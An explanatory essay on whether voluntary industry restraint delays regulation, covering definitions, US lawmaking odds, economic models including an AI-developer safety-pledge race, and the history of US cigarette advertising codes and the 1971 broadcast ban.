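# Voluntary industry restraint before regulation: historical cases and whether it buys time

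## What counts as voluntary restraint, and what it means to buy time

Voluntary restraint is a decision by a company or an industry to limit a launch, a sale, an advertisement or a line of research that no law yet forbids. It often comes while lawmakers are debating a rule on the same subject. In June 2020, for example, Amazon stopped police forces from using Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Democrats in Congress had just written limits on federal police use of the technology into a police reform bill. Amazon wrote that it hoped the moratorium "might give Congress enough time" to put suitable rules in place. Groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims kept their access. Techdirt's *Amazon Senses US Isn't Currently Receptive To Its Cop Tech* (2020) pointed out that Congress might well do nothing within the year,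 and that sales could then resume with no meaningful change.

It is hard to settle whether a halt of this kind buys time, and for whom, partly because "restraint" and "buying time" each have several meanings.

### Restraint and its neighbours

Self-regulation is the broader and more familiar term. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, by Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, uses a definition in which the target of regulation "imposes commands and consequences upon itself". This includes training standards, labels and complaint procedures, which don't necessarily keep anything off the market. Restraint is the kind of self-regulation that leaves something unbuilt, unsold or unadvertised, or limits how many people it reaches. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses "technological restraint" to mean a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. His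 term covers governments as well as companies, but would exclude a one-year pause like Amazon's.

Lobbying differs from voluntary restraint, even when the same company does both, because a lobbyist tries to change the rule without changing the product. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, warned that state AI laws were becoming inconsistent and called for a single national approach. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), does not commit any member to restraint.

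Obeying a law already in force doesn't count as voluntary restraint either, so a limit that a developer set for itself stops counting once a law requires it. For example, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to adopt safety frameworks.

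A code that changes nothing is the hardest case to exclude, because on paper it looks just like restraint. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety commitments. Cusumano and his co-authors report that later studies found it mostly failed to deliver substantial environmental improvements. Their history of Hollywood is more instructive, because a code there had little effect at first and later became real restraint. The studios founded a trade body in 1922, largely to forestall film censorship, and it drew up a list of "don'ts" and "be carefuls" that producers largely ignored as bad for business. A stricter code followed in 1930, after more than a hundred bills for tighter regulation had appeared in 44 states, but enforcement stayed loose until a Catholic organisation threatened boycotts. The date on which an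 industry adopts a code is therefore poor evidence of when restraint began, or that it began at all. The evidence has to be a change in what companies sold or showed.

### Forestalling and interim restraint

Restraint can serve opposite purposes. Forestalling restraint is meant to make a threatened rule weaker, later or unnecessary. The brewer AB InBev has been open about this kind of restraint. Its website explained that by following its voluntary marketing code "we protect our business", a passage that *The illusion of righteousness*, an article on the alcohol industry, treats as a defence against regulation. Interim restraint, which Amazon's statement describes, is meant to limit an activity until lawmakers write a rule that the company says it wants.

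Such frankness is unusual, and a company's stated motive is weak evidence of its real one. The best-documented mismatch comes from tobacco. From the 1980s, cigarette companies ran programmes with the stated aim of discouraging young people from smoking. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, examined internal papers disclosed in litigation and concluded that the industry started the programmes to forestall legislation. In a 1991 document quoted in UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), Philip Morris measured success by a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed" against its sales and marketing. The researchers found no evidence that the industry had ever studied whether the programmes reduced smoking.

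That document reached the public only after about a decade and a wave of lawsuits. No such archive exists for most companies, so sceptics are guessing about motives too. Techdirt doubted Amazon's sincerity because the company had hardly been a leading advocate of face recognition rules, which is a fair point but not proof. A company can also have several motives at once. *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, a study of industries whose products cause disease, lists some of the purposes voluntary action can serve: calming customers, standing out from rivals, and preventing or delaying regulation. Amazon was also under pressure to calm customers, because civil rights activists and AI researchers had been warning that face recognition was less accurate on women and people of colour (Fortune, 2020). Some statements fit neither category neatly. In *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental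 Supervision Tools*, for example, Mosseri (2021) promised both to listen to policymakers and to show them the product's value.

A company's conduct is better evidence than its statements of whether it wants regulation or is trying to forestall it. A company that wants a rule will probably support a specific bill and keep its own limit in place if the bill stalls. If a company drops its limit as soon as Congress loses interest, it was more likely trying to forestall regulation.

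### Two kinds of delay

"Buying time" can mean delaying a binding rule beyond when it would have arrived without the restraint, which benefits the industry. It can also mean delaying a risky product or capability, which may benefit the public if others use the extra time to prepare safeguards or rules.

Either can happen without the other. Suppose that, without restraint, a product would go on sale in year 1 and a law would follow in year 4.

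| What happens | Product on sale | Law in force | Delay of product | Delay of law | Years on sale without a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Year 1 | Year 4 | none | none | 3 |
| Industry adopts a code but keeps selling; lawmakers wait | Year 1 | Year 7 | none | 3 years | 6 |
| Company holds back the launch; lawmakers carry on | Year 3 | Year 4 | 2 years | none | 1 |
| Company holds back the launch; lawmakers wait | Year 3 | Year 7 | 2 years | 3 years | 4 |

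The last column changes by the delay of the law minus the delay of the product. This means a sincere pause can backfire. In the bottom row, the company holds its product back for two years, but lawmakers relax and pass the law three years later, so the public has a longer unregulated period than if the company had done nothing. The arithmetic assumes the law is equally good in every row, but lawmakers who wait may write a better or weaker one.

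British cigarette labelling resembles the second row. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, date the government's first voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry to 1972. Under it, packs carried "health hints", such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became mandatory only in 1991. Cigarettes stayed on sale throughout, so the agreement did not delay the product. It delayed the law by at most 19 years, and probably less, since nobody knows when Parliament would have acted without it.

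### How a rule becomes binding in the United States

Most of the well-known cases are American, and "the threat of regulation" there can mean several things, some much more threatening than others.

A federal bill has to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form, and then the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. Committees in each chamber decide which bills go forward. A bill that hasn't passed when a two-year Congress ends expires, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

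When Congress has already given an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration the power to act, the agency can make a rule without a new vote in Congress. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with the force of law. Opponents can sue, arguing that the agency has gone beyond its powers. Congress can also cancel a rule, but seldom does. *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024* (Hay and Perez, 2025) counts 461 attempts under the main procedure for this, of which 37 reached the president and 20 became law. An industry facing an agency that already has the power to act therefore has more to fear if the courts refuse to help than if Congress does nothing.

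State laws apply only within the state, but for a company that sells nationwide, laws in a few large states can matter as much as laws passed by Congress. There are many states, and some move quickly. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 144 became law. Trackers differ on what to include, and Brennen's total for the year is 159.

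Federal pre-emption is the power of national law to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal, from a Republican and a Democratic member of the House. Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, but how far the executive branch can do so alone is disputed. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase those laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Pre-emption complicates any count of years until regulation, because a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws is a binding rule but may also be what the industry wanted.

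### The missing row

The top row of the invented timeline above shows what would have happened without the restraint. In real cases, one can only estimate this counterfactual, and several things bias the estimate.

Most bills fail with or without industry restraint, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that restraint stopped it. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, and roughly 300 become law, according to PolicyRisk's *How a Bill Becomes Law*. Even if restraint stopped every bill it was used against, it would prevent only about three laws for every hundred ordinary bills. The other 97 would have failed anyway, though the industry could take credit for them too.

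A bill's odds of becoming law improve a great deal as it advances. In 2015 and 2016 the House passed 896 of the 6,634 measures introduced there, about one in seven, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017). Volden and Wiseman's *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (2024) found that, of the bills that passed the House between 2017 and 2023, 28% became law on their own in each of the three Congresses studied. Another 7% to 12% became law as part of larger packages, and more than half died in the Senate without any action there. So even a bill that has passed the House is more likely to fail than to become law, but restraint at that stage could plausibly change the result in a third of cases or more. It therefore matters whether the industry faced a credible threat, meaning a proposed rule that it had reason to think would pass and survive in court.

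These rates are crude. They include minor and ceremonial measures and bills that sponsors introduced to make a point, so a serious bill with public anger behind it has better odds than they suggest. Packages also complicate the count, since a bill can seem to fail while its text becomes law under another name.

Industries that restrain themselves usually lobby at the same time. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade body, asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as a legislative tool. *The architecture of the state was transformed* cites a journalist in Colombia who said the food industry's self-regulation agreement was adopted to avoid a tax on sugary drinks. It also describes food companies taking part directly in policymaking. When a proposal fails after an industry has offered a code, met the ministers and helped shape the policy, the effect of the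 code cannot be cleanly separated from the effect of the lobbying.

Comparing places with and without restraint doesn't fully solve this problem, because industries choose where to use it. *Harmful Marketing*, a review of marketing and health, describes a tobacco campaign, ostensibly aimed at parents, that ran in states already considering limits on marketing to the young. Those states were more likely than others to pass a law. A researcher who simply compared states could find more laws where the campaign ran and conclude that it had failed or had provoked legislation, even if it had stopped some laws. This bias makes restraint look less effective, the opposite of the bias that failing bills produce.

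Finally, the famous cases are a selected sample. Cusumano and his co-authors say that theirs is "not a random sample" and that the industries they chose had features earlier research associates with success, such as a small number of similar firms. Tobacco is famous partly because courts opened its files. Maas points out in Verfassungsblog that technologies proposed but never built tend to end up as footnotes, so a history drawn from memorable events will undercount restraint. Nobody has a full list of cases from which to work out how often restraint delays a law.

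### Five questions for any case

Without such a list, the practical approach is to ask the same questions about each case and see how much of the outcome could be due to restraint after accounting for other causes.

1. What did the company or industry hold back?
2. Who took part, and how completely? (This covers breadth, the share of the industry that joined, and depth, how far each member went beyond the law, which experimenters have varied separately.)
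3. Which rule was the threat, and how close was it to becoming law?
4. What did the law do next?
5. What else could explain the outcome?

The British cigarette agreement shows how much the last of these can matter. The industry gave up almost nothing and, according to Gilmore and her co-authors, regularly breached what it had agreed. A 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company shows that the companies knew such agreements did not work, and Gilmore and her co-authors argue that firms promoted them to prevent mandatory rules. Mandatory rules did not come for nearly two decades. But successive governments had preferred partnership with the industry to regulation, and the 1991 warnings resulted from a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed. Some of those 19 years must therefore be attributed to ministers who did not want a law anyway.

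## Why a threatened industry holds back: the economic models

Economists have used models to try to work out when an industry can strike a bargain like the British cigarette makers', how much it has to offer and who pays for it. The models describe hypothetical industries, so they can't establish what happened in a real one, but they show the conditions under which restraint would delay a law. Their results differ, and in one model restraint brings the law about.

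### The smallest cut that works

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models voluntary pollution cuts as a way to keep the public from lobbying for regulation. Firms first choose how much to cut. The public sees the result and decides whether to organise for a law. Organising takes money and effort, because people have to find members, raise funds and learn the subject. If the public organises, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines a binding standard. If it doesn't organise, no law is passed and the public gets only the voluntary cut.

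Firms can reason backwards through these stages. Suppose a law would require a cut of L from every firm, the public values each unit of the cut at b, and organising costs F. If firms have already cut v on average, a law would add only L − v, which is worth b(L − v) to the public. The public stays at home when

b(L − v) ≤ F,

so the smallest cut that keeps it there is v* = L − F/b.

Take ten equal firms and a law that would require a cut of 10 from each. The public gains 3 for each unit by which the law exceeds the average voluntary cut, and organising costs 12. The public stays at home when 3(10 − v) ≤ 12, so a cut of 6 is enough. (In the full model the standard comes out of the lobbying contest. Here it is fixed at 10 to keep the sums simple.)

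The less it costs the public to organise, the more the firms must cut. If a scandal leaves behind a campaign group with members and money, and F falls from 12 to 6, the firms must cut 8. If F is 30 or more, organising isn't worth the cost to the public even when the industry does nothing, so the firms don't need to cut.

The model has so far assumed that an organised public is certain to win. If it wins only with probability p but pays the 12 either way, the condition becomes 3p(10 − v) ≤ 12, and the sufficient cut is 10 − 4/p. The firms need to cut 5 at p = 0.8, only 2 at p = 0.5, and nothing at 0.4 or below. On average, even a bill that has passed the US House has no better than a 0.4 chance of becoming law, so with these numbers it would produce no restraint. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model generally implies less restraint when a bill is less likely to pass, so an industry that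 holds back a lot against a bill with poor prospects probably has some other reason, such as nervous customers.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose there are ten firms, and each unit of cutting costs a firm 1. With no voluntary restraint, the public spends 12 on organising and wins cuts of 10 units per firm. These cuts are worth 30 to the public, so its net gain is 18, and the firms pay 100 between them. If each firm instead cuts 6 units voluntarily, the public gains the same 18 without organising, and the firms pay only 60. The firms save 40, plus whatever they would have spent on lobbying.

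This is why economists don't automatically regard restraint meant to forestall regulation as a trick. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which it leaves nobody worse off, counting what both sides would have spent on influencing policy. Each firm still pollutes 4 units more than it would under the law. The public accepts this because fighting for the law would cost it as much as the extra reduction is worth.

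The bargain has two drawbacks. The model's "public" includes only the people who would do the organising, and they count only their own gains and costs. Anyone else who would benefit from the law, such as a child or a person living abroad, loses 4 units of protection and saves no organising costs. The bargain may also be temporary, because once the public stands down, the firms keep cutting only if it could organise again. If public anger makes organising practical once a decade, the firms can cut 6 units while the anger lasts, then let their cuts shrink towards zero.

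The argument also depends on the assumption that people will accept weaker regulation when firms act first. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests this assumption in survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials.

### Free riding

Unlike a law, a voluntary cut binds only the firms that join. In the example, the public looks at the average, so the ten firms together need to cut 60, and each holdout leaves more for the others to cut.

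| Firms that cut nothing | Cut needed from each of the others | Saving for each of the others, compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | −2 |

Firms that join can make up for holdouts by cutting more themselves, but only up to a point. With three holdouts, the other seven firms still do slightly better than they would under the law. With four, the other six gain nothing. With five, the other five would have to cut more than the law requires, so they would prefer the law, and the scheme fails.

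Every firm would like to be one of the first three holdouts. If one firm drops out and the other nine cover for it, it cuts 0 instead of 6, and each of the others cuts 0.7 more. The nine still prefer cutting 6.7 to the 10 a law would require. But if they stay at 6, the average falls to 5.4, a law becomes worth 13.8 to the public, and the public organises. The holdout then has to cut 10. A firm therefore gains by dropping out if it thinks the chance that its exit will bring on the law is below 60%, because at 60% its expected cut is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as if it had stayed in.

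That bet looks safer in a larger industry. If one firm out of a hundred drops out, the average falls only to 5.94 and the value of a law rises only to 12.18, barely above the cost of organising. A firm that doesn't know the public's costs exactly can easily persuade itself that nobody will react. If many firms reason this way, the law passes, although all of them would have preferred the voluntary scheme.

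Maxwell and colleagues find that firms able to collude on their cuts can forestall a law over a wider range of organising costs than firms that decide separately. This fits what Cusumano and his co-authors observe, that self-regulation has tended to succeed in industries with a few similar firms. It also means that a threatened industry gains more from a trade body with real power over its members than from a generous code that members can ignore.

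### Why a regulator would wait

In the pollution game everyone moves once, so restraint can prevent a law but can't delay one. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model public regulation, self-regulation by firms and boycotts by activists over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

The two effects have the same cause. Writing and enforcing a rule is expensive, so a regulator would rather the firm fixed the problem itself, and has a reason to wait. The firm would rather fix the problem on its own terms than have a rule imposed, but it would most like to change nothing, so each side waits for the other.

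A simplified example, which uses invented numbers and ignores interest, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the harm costs society 2 a year and a public rule costs 10 to set up and run. The firm gains 1 a year by holding out, and a public rule would cost it 4 more than self-regulation. If self-regulation were impossible, the regulator would act at once because it would have no reason to wait.

If self-regulation is possible, the two sides can settle into a standoff in which neither can predict when the other will move. The regulator is willing to wait another year, at a cost of 2, only if there is about a 20% chance that the firm will act in that year and save it 10 in administrative costs. The firm gains 1 by holding out for another year but loses an extra 4 if the regulator acts first, so it is willing to hold out only if the chance of that is about 25%. Together, the two rates give an average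 wait of about 2.2 years. The firm moves first in about 44% of cases, which saves 4.4 in administrative costs on average. But the harm continues at 2 a year during the wait, for a total of 4.4, which cancels out the entire saving.

On average, the firm ends up as well off as if it had self-regulated on the first day, which is 4 units better off than under an immediate rule. People who suffer the harm but don't pay the regulator's costs are 4.4 units worse off.

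By the same logic, Egorov and Harstad find that who gains from private politics depends on whether a regulator is prepared to step in. If none is, the alternative to activism is that nothing happens. Firms self-regulate to prevent or end a boycott, so activists gain from private politics and firms lose. When there is an active regulator, the alternative is a public rule, which firms self-regulate to avoid, and private politics helps them at the activists' expense. An activist group that wins a voluntary commitment may therefore have helped or harmed its cause, depending on what the government would otherwise have done.

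The delay depends on several assumptions. The regulator must have been willing to act soon, since otherwise there would be no imminent regulation to delay. Public regulation must cost the regulator more than self-regulation does. The regulator must also consider the firm's own measures good enough to leave alone, and be unable to commit to a date. If it could credibly announce a deadline, the firm would have good reason to act just before it, and the delay could not last past the deadline.

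### Restraint as a discount on risk

Real industries rarely know exactly how much restraint is enough. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, study a monopolist that can lower the risk of regulation but can't remove it. In their model, restraint means charging less than the firm would without the threat.

The threat comes from a group of N legislators. Any of them can introduce a bill to regulate the firm, at a personal cost K in time and effort. Regulation brings a benefit B, which is larger when the firm's price is higher. Each legislator values that benefit equally whoever introduces the bill, so legislators free ride on one another just as firms do. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, sets out the solution. Each legislator introduces a bill with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and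 waiting, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1)).

With 100 legislators and a benefit twice the cost of a bill, the chance of regulation is about 50% in each period. If the firm lowers its price until the benefit is only 1.25 times the cost, the chance falls to about 20%, and the average time until regulation rises from two periods to five. Customers get a lower price in the meantime, though usually not as low as the regulated one. Adding legislators lowers the chance of regulation, because each can leave the work to more colleagues.

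The firm stops lowering its price when the profit it gives up on today's sales outweighs the reduction in the risk of regulation, so it usually accepts some risk. In this model, restraint may have worked even if a law follows, because it may have given the firm three extra periods without regulation.

Saglam adds the assumption that legislators don't know the firm's production costs. In his simulations, the threatened firm always holds its price down, and an inefficient firm holds it down more. A firm whose costs are close to the highest that legislators think possible may even charge less under threat than regulation would allow. In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram (2006) used the pharmaceutical industry to test the basic prediction that political pressure lowers prices before any law does.

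### When restraint invites the law

So far, lawmakers have seen restraint only as a reduction in harm, but it can also be evidence of what cuts cost. If firms cut 6 and stay profitable, the public may conclude that a cut of 14 is affordable. In the pollution example, a law would then be worth 3(14 − 6) = 24 to the public, twice the cost of organising, so restraint that was supposed to keep the public from organising would cause it to organise.

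Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, shows that a company may adopt a cleaner technology voluntarily because it wants regulation. In the model, two firms can use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. Both know how much the clean one costs, but the government doesn't, and it is pessimistic enough about the cost that it won't regulate without more information. One firm is better at using the clean technology. By adopting it early and at a loss, that firm shows the government that the cost is bearable. The government then makes the clean technology compulsory, which hurts the rival more than the firm that adopted it first.

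To convince the government that the clean technology is cheap, the better firm has to adopt it early, at a loss it would not accept if the technology were costly. An announcement would not be credible, because the firm gains from regulation whether or not the technology is cheap. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the better firm's extra cost is either zero or an eighth of the highest price any customer would pay, and its rival's extra cost is always higher by a quarter of that price. If the better firm's extra cost is zero, regulation raises its profit per period by 56% and cuts the rival's by 75%. If it is an eighth, regulation still raises the better firm's profit by 27%, but adopting early loses it 44% of a period's profit. Adopting early as a bluff is therefore profitable only if the period after regulation counts at least 1.65 times as much as the one before. When it counts for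 more than that, firms sometimes bluff, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that costs more than it is worth.

A rule requiring clean technology can also keep out new competitors. In another of Denicolò's examples, a potential entrant could recover its start-up costs using the dirty technology but not the clean one. The established firm would rather be a regulated monopolist than share an unregulated market, so it adopts the clean technology to prompt the government to require it.

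Arco, an American oil company, may have acted this way. It developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base the state's 1996 standards on it. The industry's trade association strongly opposed the new rules, and the market became more concentrated after the rules tightened. DuPont, a chemical company, left an industry alliance in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. It held patents on substitutes at the time. Neither case proves that the company meant to signal, and Denicolò calls the conditions for signalling restrictive.

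His argument makes it harder to judge a company's sincerity by its conduct, because a company that backs a specific bill may want it in order to hurt its competitors. Disagreement within the industry is a more useful clue. Firms trying to forestall a rule share an interest in preventing it, so if the largest firm asks for the rule while its trade body fights it, signalling is a better explanation than forestalling.

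Restraint can also signal the opposite, that compliance is expensive. Saglam summarises a 2005 model by Heyes in which firms with high compliance costs use self-regulation to reveal those costs and so obtain a milder rule. Whether restraint invites a law or softens it therefore depends partly on what lawmakers learn about how much stricter rules would cost.

### Pledges in an AI race

In all these models, the pressure comes from a possible law. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead examines whether competitors can hold one another to a promise. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed s but carries a probability r of a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's winnings. In a simulated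 population of 100, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if s(1 − r) > 1, where s is the speed of unsafe development and r is its risk. At a speed of 1.5, this holds for any risk below about 33%. Unsafe development spreads under a much weaker condition, 3s(1 − r) > 1, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. At the same speed, this holds for any risk below about 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development therefore spreads even though it leaves all developers worse off than if they had all stayed safe.

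In Han and colleagues' model, developers can pledge to be safe before the race starts. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down as a penalty, either by the other developer, which also loses some speed by punishing, or by an outside institution. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty. Developers willing to pledge protect themselves by racing unsafely against any that refuse, although the results are similar in a version where they stay safe regardless.

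These rules make unsafe development less common in the dangerous middle range of risk than punishment alone does, especially when punishing others greatly harms the punisher. When risk is low, developers don't pledge and instead go fast, which is the better outcome in the model. Penalties on all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had pledged, would suppress it at low risk too.

These results depend on the penalty, which in the main simulations cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest rival. An institutional penalty half as large only removes the cheat's speed advantage, and it works less well in the middle range. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise safety and then ignore the promise. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts or damage to a violator's public reputation. A public promise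 backed by neither differs from the commitments in their model.

Their definition of a good outcome also leaves out harm to bystanders. In a disaster, the reckless developer only loses its winnings, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If harm to bystanders were included, safety would be better for society at lower risks too, where developers in the model would still choose not to pledge. Restraining them would take a rule that applies whether or not they agree to it.

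## Tobacco and e-cigarettes

The American cigarette industry of the 1960s came close to the ideal case in the economic models. Six firms held over 99% of the market, according to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, so they could easily watch one another. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, but Congress did not give a federal agency general power over cigarettes until 2009. The companies offered various forms of restraint throughout those 45 years, but other factors better explain most of the delay.

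### From the Frank Statement to the labelling law

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the cigarette companies bought space in hundreds of newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They promised to fund research into smoking and health and to cooperate with public health officials. This was not restraint, because no company gave up a product or an advertisement. The statement also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the companies set up to cast doubt on the evidence, according to *Harmful Marketing*. That doubt, rather than voluntary restraint, could explain nearly every later delay in regulation.

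The first serious threat of regulation came ten years later, in January 1964. On 11 January, the Surgeon General's advisory committee reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Bills followed within days, but none passed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive advertising, was a greater threat to the industry because it could act without a new law. On 18 January, it gave notice that it intended to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements (dates from Klebe, 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*).

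Within a month of the FTC's hearings, the industry announced a voluntary advertising code, which EBSCO describes as a signal to Congress that the companies could regulate themselves and that the FTC was in the way. Nine manufacturers signed. Time called the code a clear attempt to forestall or soften the FTC's controls, and listed its terms:

- no advertisements in college newspapers and no free samples on campus;
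- no athletes' testimonials, and no models who were or looked younger than 25;
- no suggestion that smoking is essential to social prominence, success or sexual attraction;
- an administrator from outside the industry, with a veto over all advertising and the power to impose penalties of up to $100,000.

Before agreeing on any of this, the companies quietly checked that the Justice Department would not prosecute them under antitrust law, which bars rivals from colluding.

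The companies gave up much less than they promised, even though the code covered almost the whole market and had an enforcer who could impose real penalties, which should have solved the free-riding problem. Time magazine thought the tattooed Marlboro men might have to go, but Marlboro was still using its cowboy to advertise cigarettes in the 1990s. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed 32 years of advertising and concluded that companies regularly violated the code's main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting it and left it out of the 1990 revision.

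The FTC issued its rule on 23 June 1964 despite the code, but Congress stopped it. A House committee asked the agency to wait, and in July 1965 President Johnson signed a labelling law. From January 1966 every pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* notes that this was milder than some of the alternatives. The law required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one until July 1969.

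This episode has an unusually good counterfactual because the FTC had already written the rule that Congress displaced. According to EBSCO, that rule would have required warnings on packs from January 1965, so the law delayed them by a year. Klebe gives July 1965 as the date for the rule as a whole, but manufacturers did not have to put warnings in press and billboard advertisements until early 1972, a delay of about six and a half years. This is an upper limit, since the companies would certainly have challenged the FTC's authority in court and might have won.

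It's much harder to say how much of that delay was due to the code. It gave sympathetic members of Congress a respectable reason to overrule the FTC, but members from tobacco-growing states hardly needed one, and the companies were also lobbying hard. Smokers had also calmed down. Time reported that cigarette sales in April 1964 were almost 5% higher than a year earlier.

### The offer to leave the air

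In June 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, surprised the industry by applying its "fairness doctrine" to cigarette advertisements. The doctrine obliged stations that aired one side of a controversial issue to air the other as well, so stations that carried cigarette advertisements now also had to carry a significant amount of anti-smoking material. A federal appeals court upheld the order in an opinion by Judge Bazelon.

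Doron values this free airtime at about $50 million a year from 1968 to 1970, when the industry was spending around $225 million a year on broadcast advertising. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year in those three years. Doron's average for 1964 to 1970 is 1.6%, which implies a fall of only about 0.9% a year before the spots began. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the faster decline, but the industry had good reason to want the spots off the air.

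The industry also had reason to want its own advertisements gone. Doron argues that cigarette advertising mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, and a Philip Morris executive said the same in 1971. The executive had an interest in saying so, but *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) independently found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the broadcast ban, although it had stimulated competition beforehand. Suppose each of two firms spends $10 million a year on television advertising and would lose $15 million of business to the other if it stopped alone. Neither will stop, though each would be $10 million better off if both did. A joint halt would also remove the advertisements that entitled opponents of smoking to free airtime.

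A joint halt to broadcast advertising, however, was arguably collusion, and broadcasters who lost the advertising could have sued for three times their losses. The companies therefore needed Congress to exempt them from antitrust law before they could agree to stop.

By 1969 the cigarette companies were also running out of time. An earlier industry assessment, reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), had counted more than 13 bills in Congress to restrict cigarette sales and advertising. It concluded that the industry might escape restrictive legislation for another year, but that prospects for 1969, when the limits on the FTC would lapse, were "far less optimistic". If Congress did nothing, the agencies would be free to act once those limits lapsed on 1 July. The FCC published a proposal to ban cigarette commercials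 from radio and television, explaining that Congress should know what the agency might do unless told otherwise.

On 22 July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine manufacturers would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970, when their contracts expired, or at the end of 1969 if broadcasters agreed. According to Time's *Tobacco*, both agencies promised to drop their own proposals if the plan worked. The broadcasters, who had suggested a phase-out over three years (Doron says four), were appalled, and their trade association set out to fight the antitrust exemption.

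The companies ended up not needing the exemption, because Congress banned the advertisements itself and companies that obey a statute can't be accused of colluding. President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on 1 April 1970, and the ban took effect on 2 January 1971, three or four months later than Cullman had offered to end the commercials. The industry therefore never carried out its offer voluntarily, and the offer delayed no law. If anything, it brought the ban forward, since by Doron's count the anti-cigarette bloc in the House never had more than forty members and could hardly have passed a ban over the industry's objections.

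### What the companies got for it

Mother Jones describes a bargain in which the companies got something in return: references to cancer and other diseases disappeared from the warning label, and industry lawyers inserted a clause pre-empting state law. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause barred some claims about inadequate warnings but allowed others, including fraud claims, so the magazine overstates its effect when it describes the clause as essentially blocking damages in state liability suits. The clause was still a valuable defence for two decades.

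It is less certain whether the ban itself made cigarette companies richer. According to Doron, a 1968 report by the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that a broadcast ban that year would have raised companies' earnings per share by between roughly 25% and more than 60%. After the ban, the industry's advertising bill fell by $80 million in a year, and new firms found it very hard to launch a national brand without television. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) also found that competition among cigarette firms declined.

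Doron claims that smoking increased as a result. Total sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. But his figures for the decline before the ban are per person, and total sales rise with the population even when people smoke no more, so the turnaround was smaller than it looks. The share of American adults who smoke kept falling over the longer run, from 42.4% in 1965 to just under 21% in 2005, according to Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*.

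The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined how investors reacted to the ban and got results that conflicted with an earlier study. Wooster and Gallet (2005) looked at 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that anti-smoking policies cost the industry about $1.5 billion. Even with that loss, the companies could still have preferred the ban to the most likely alternative, in which their advertising would continue to prompt anti-smoking spots.

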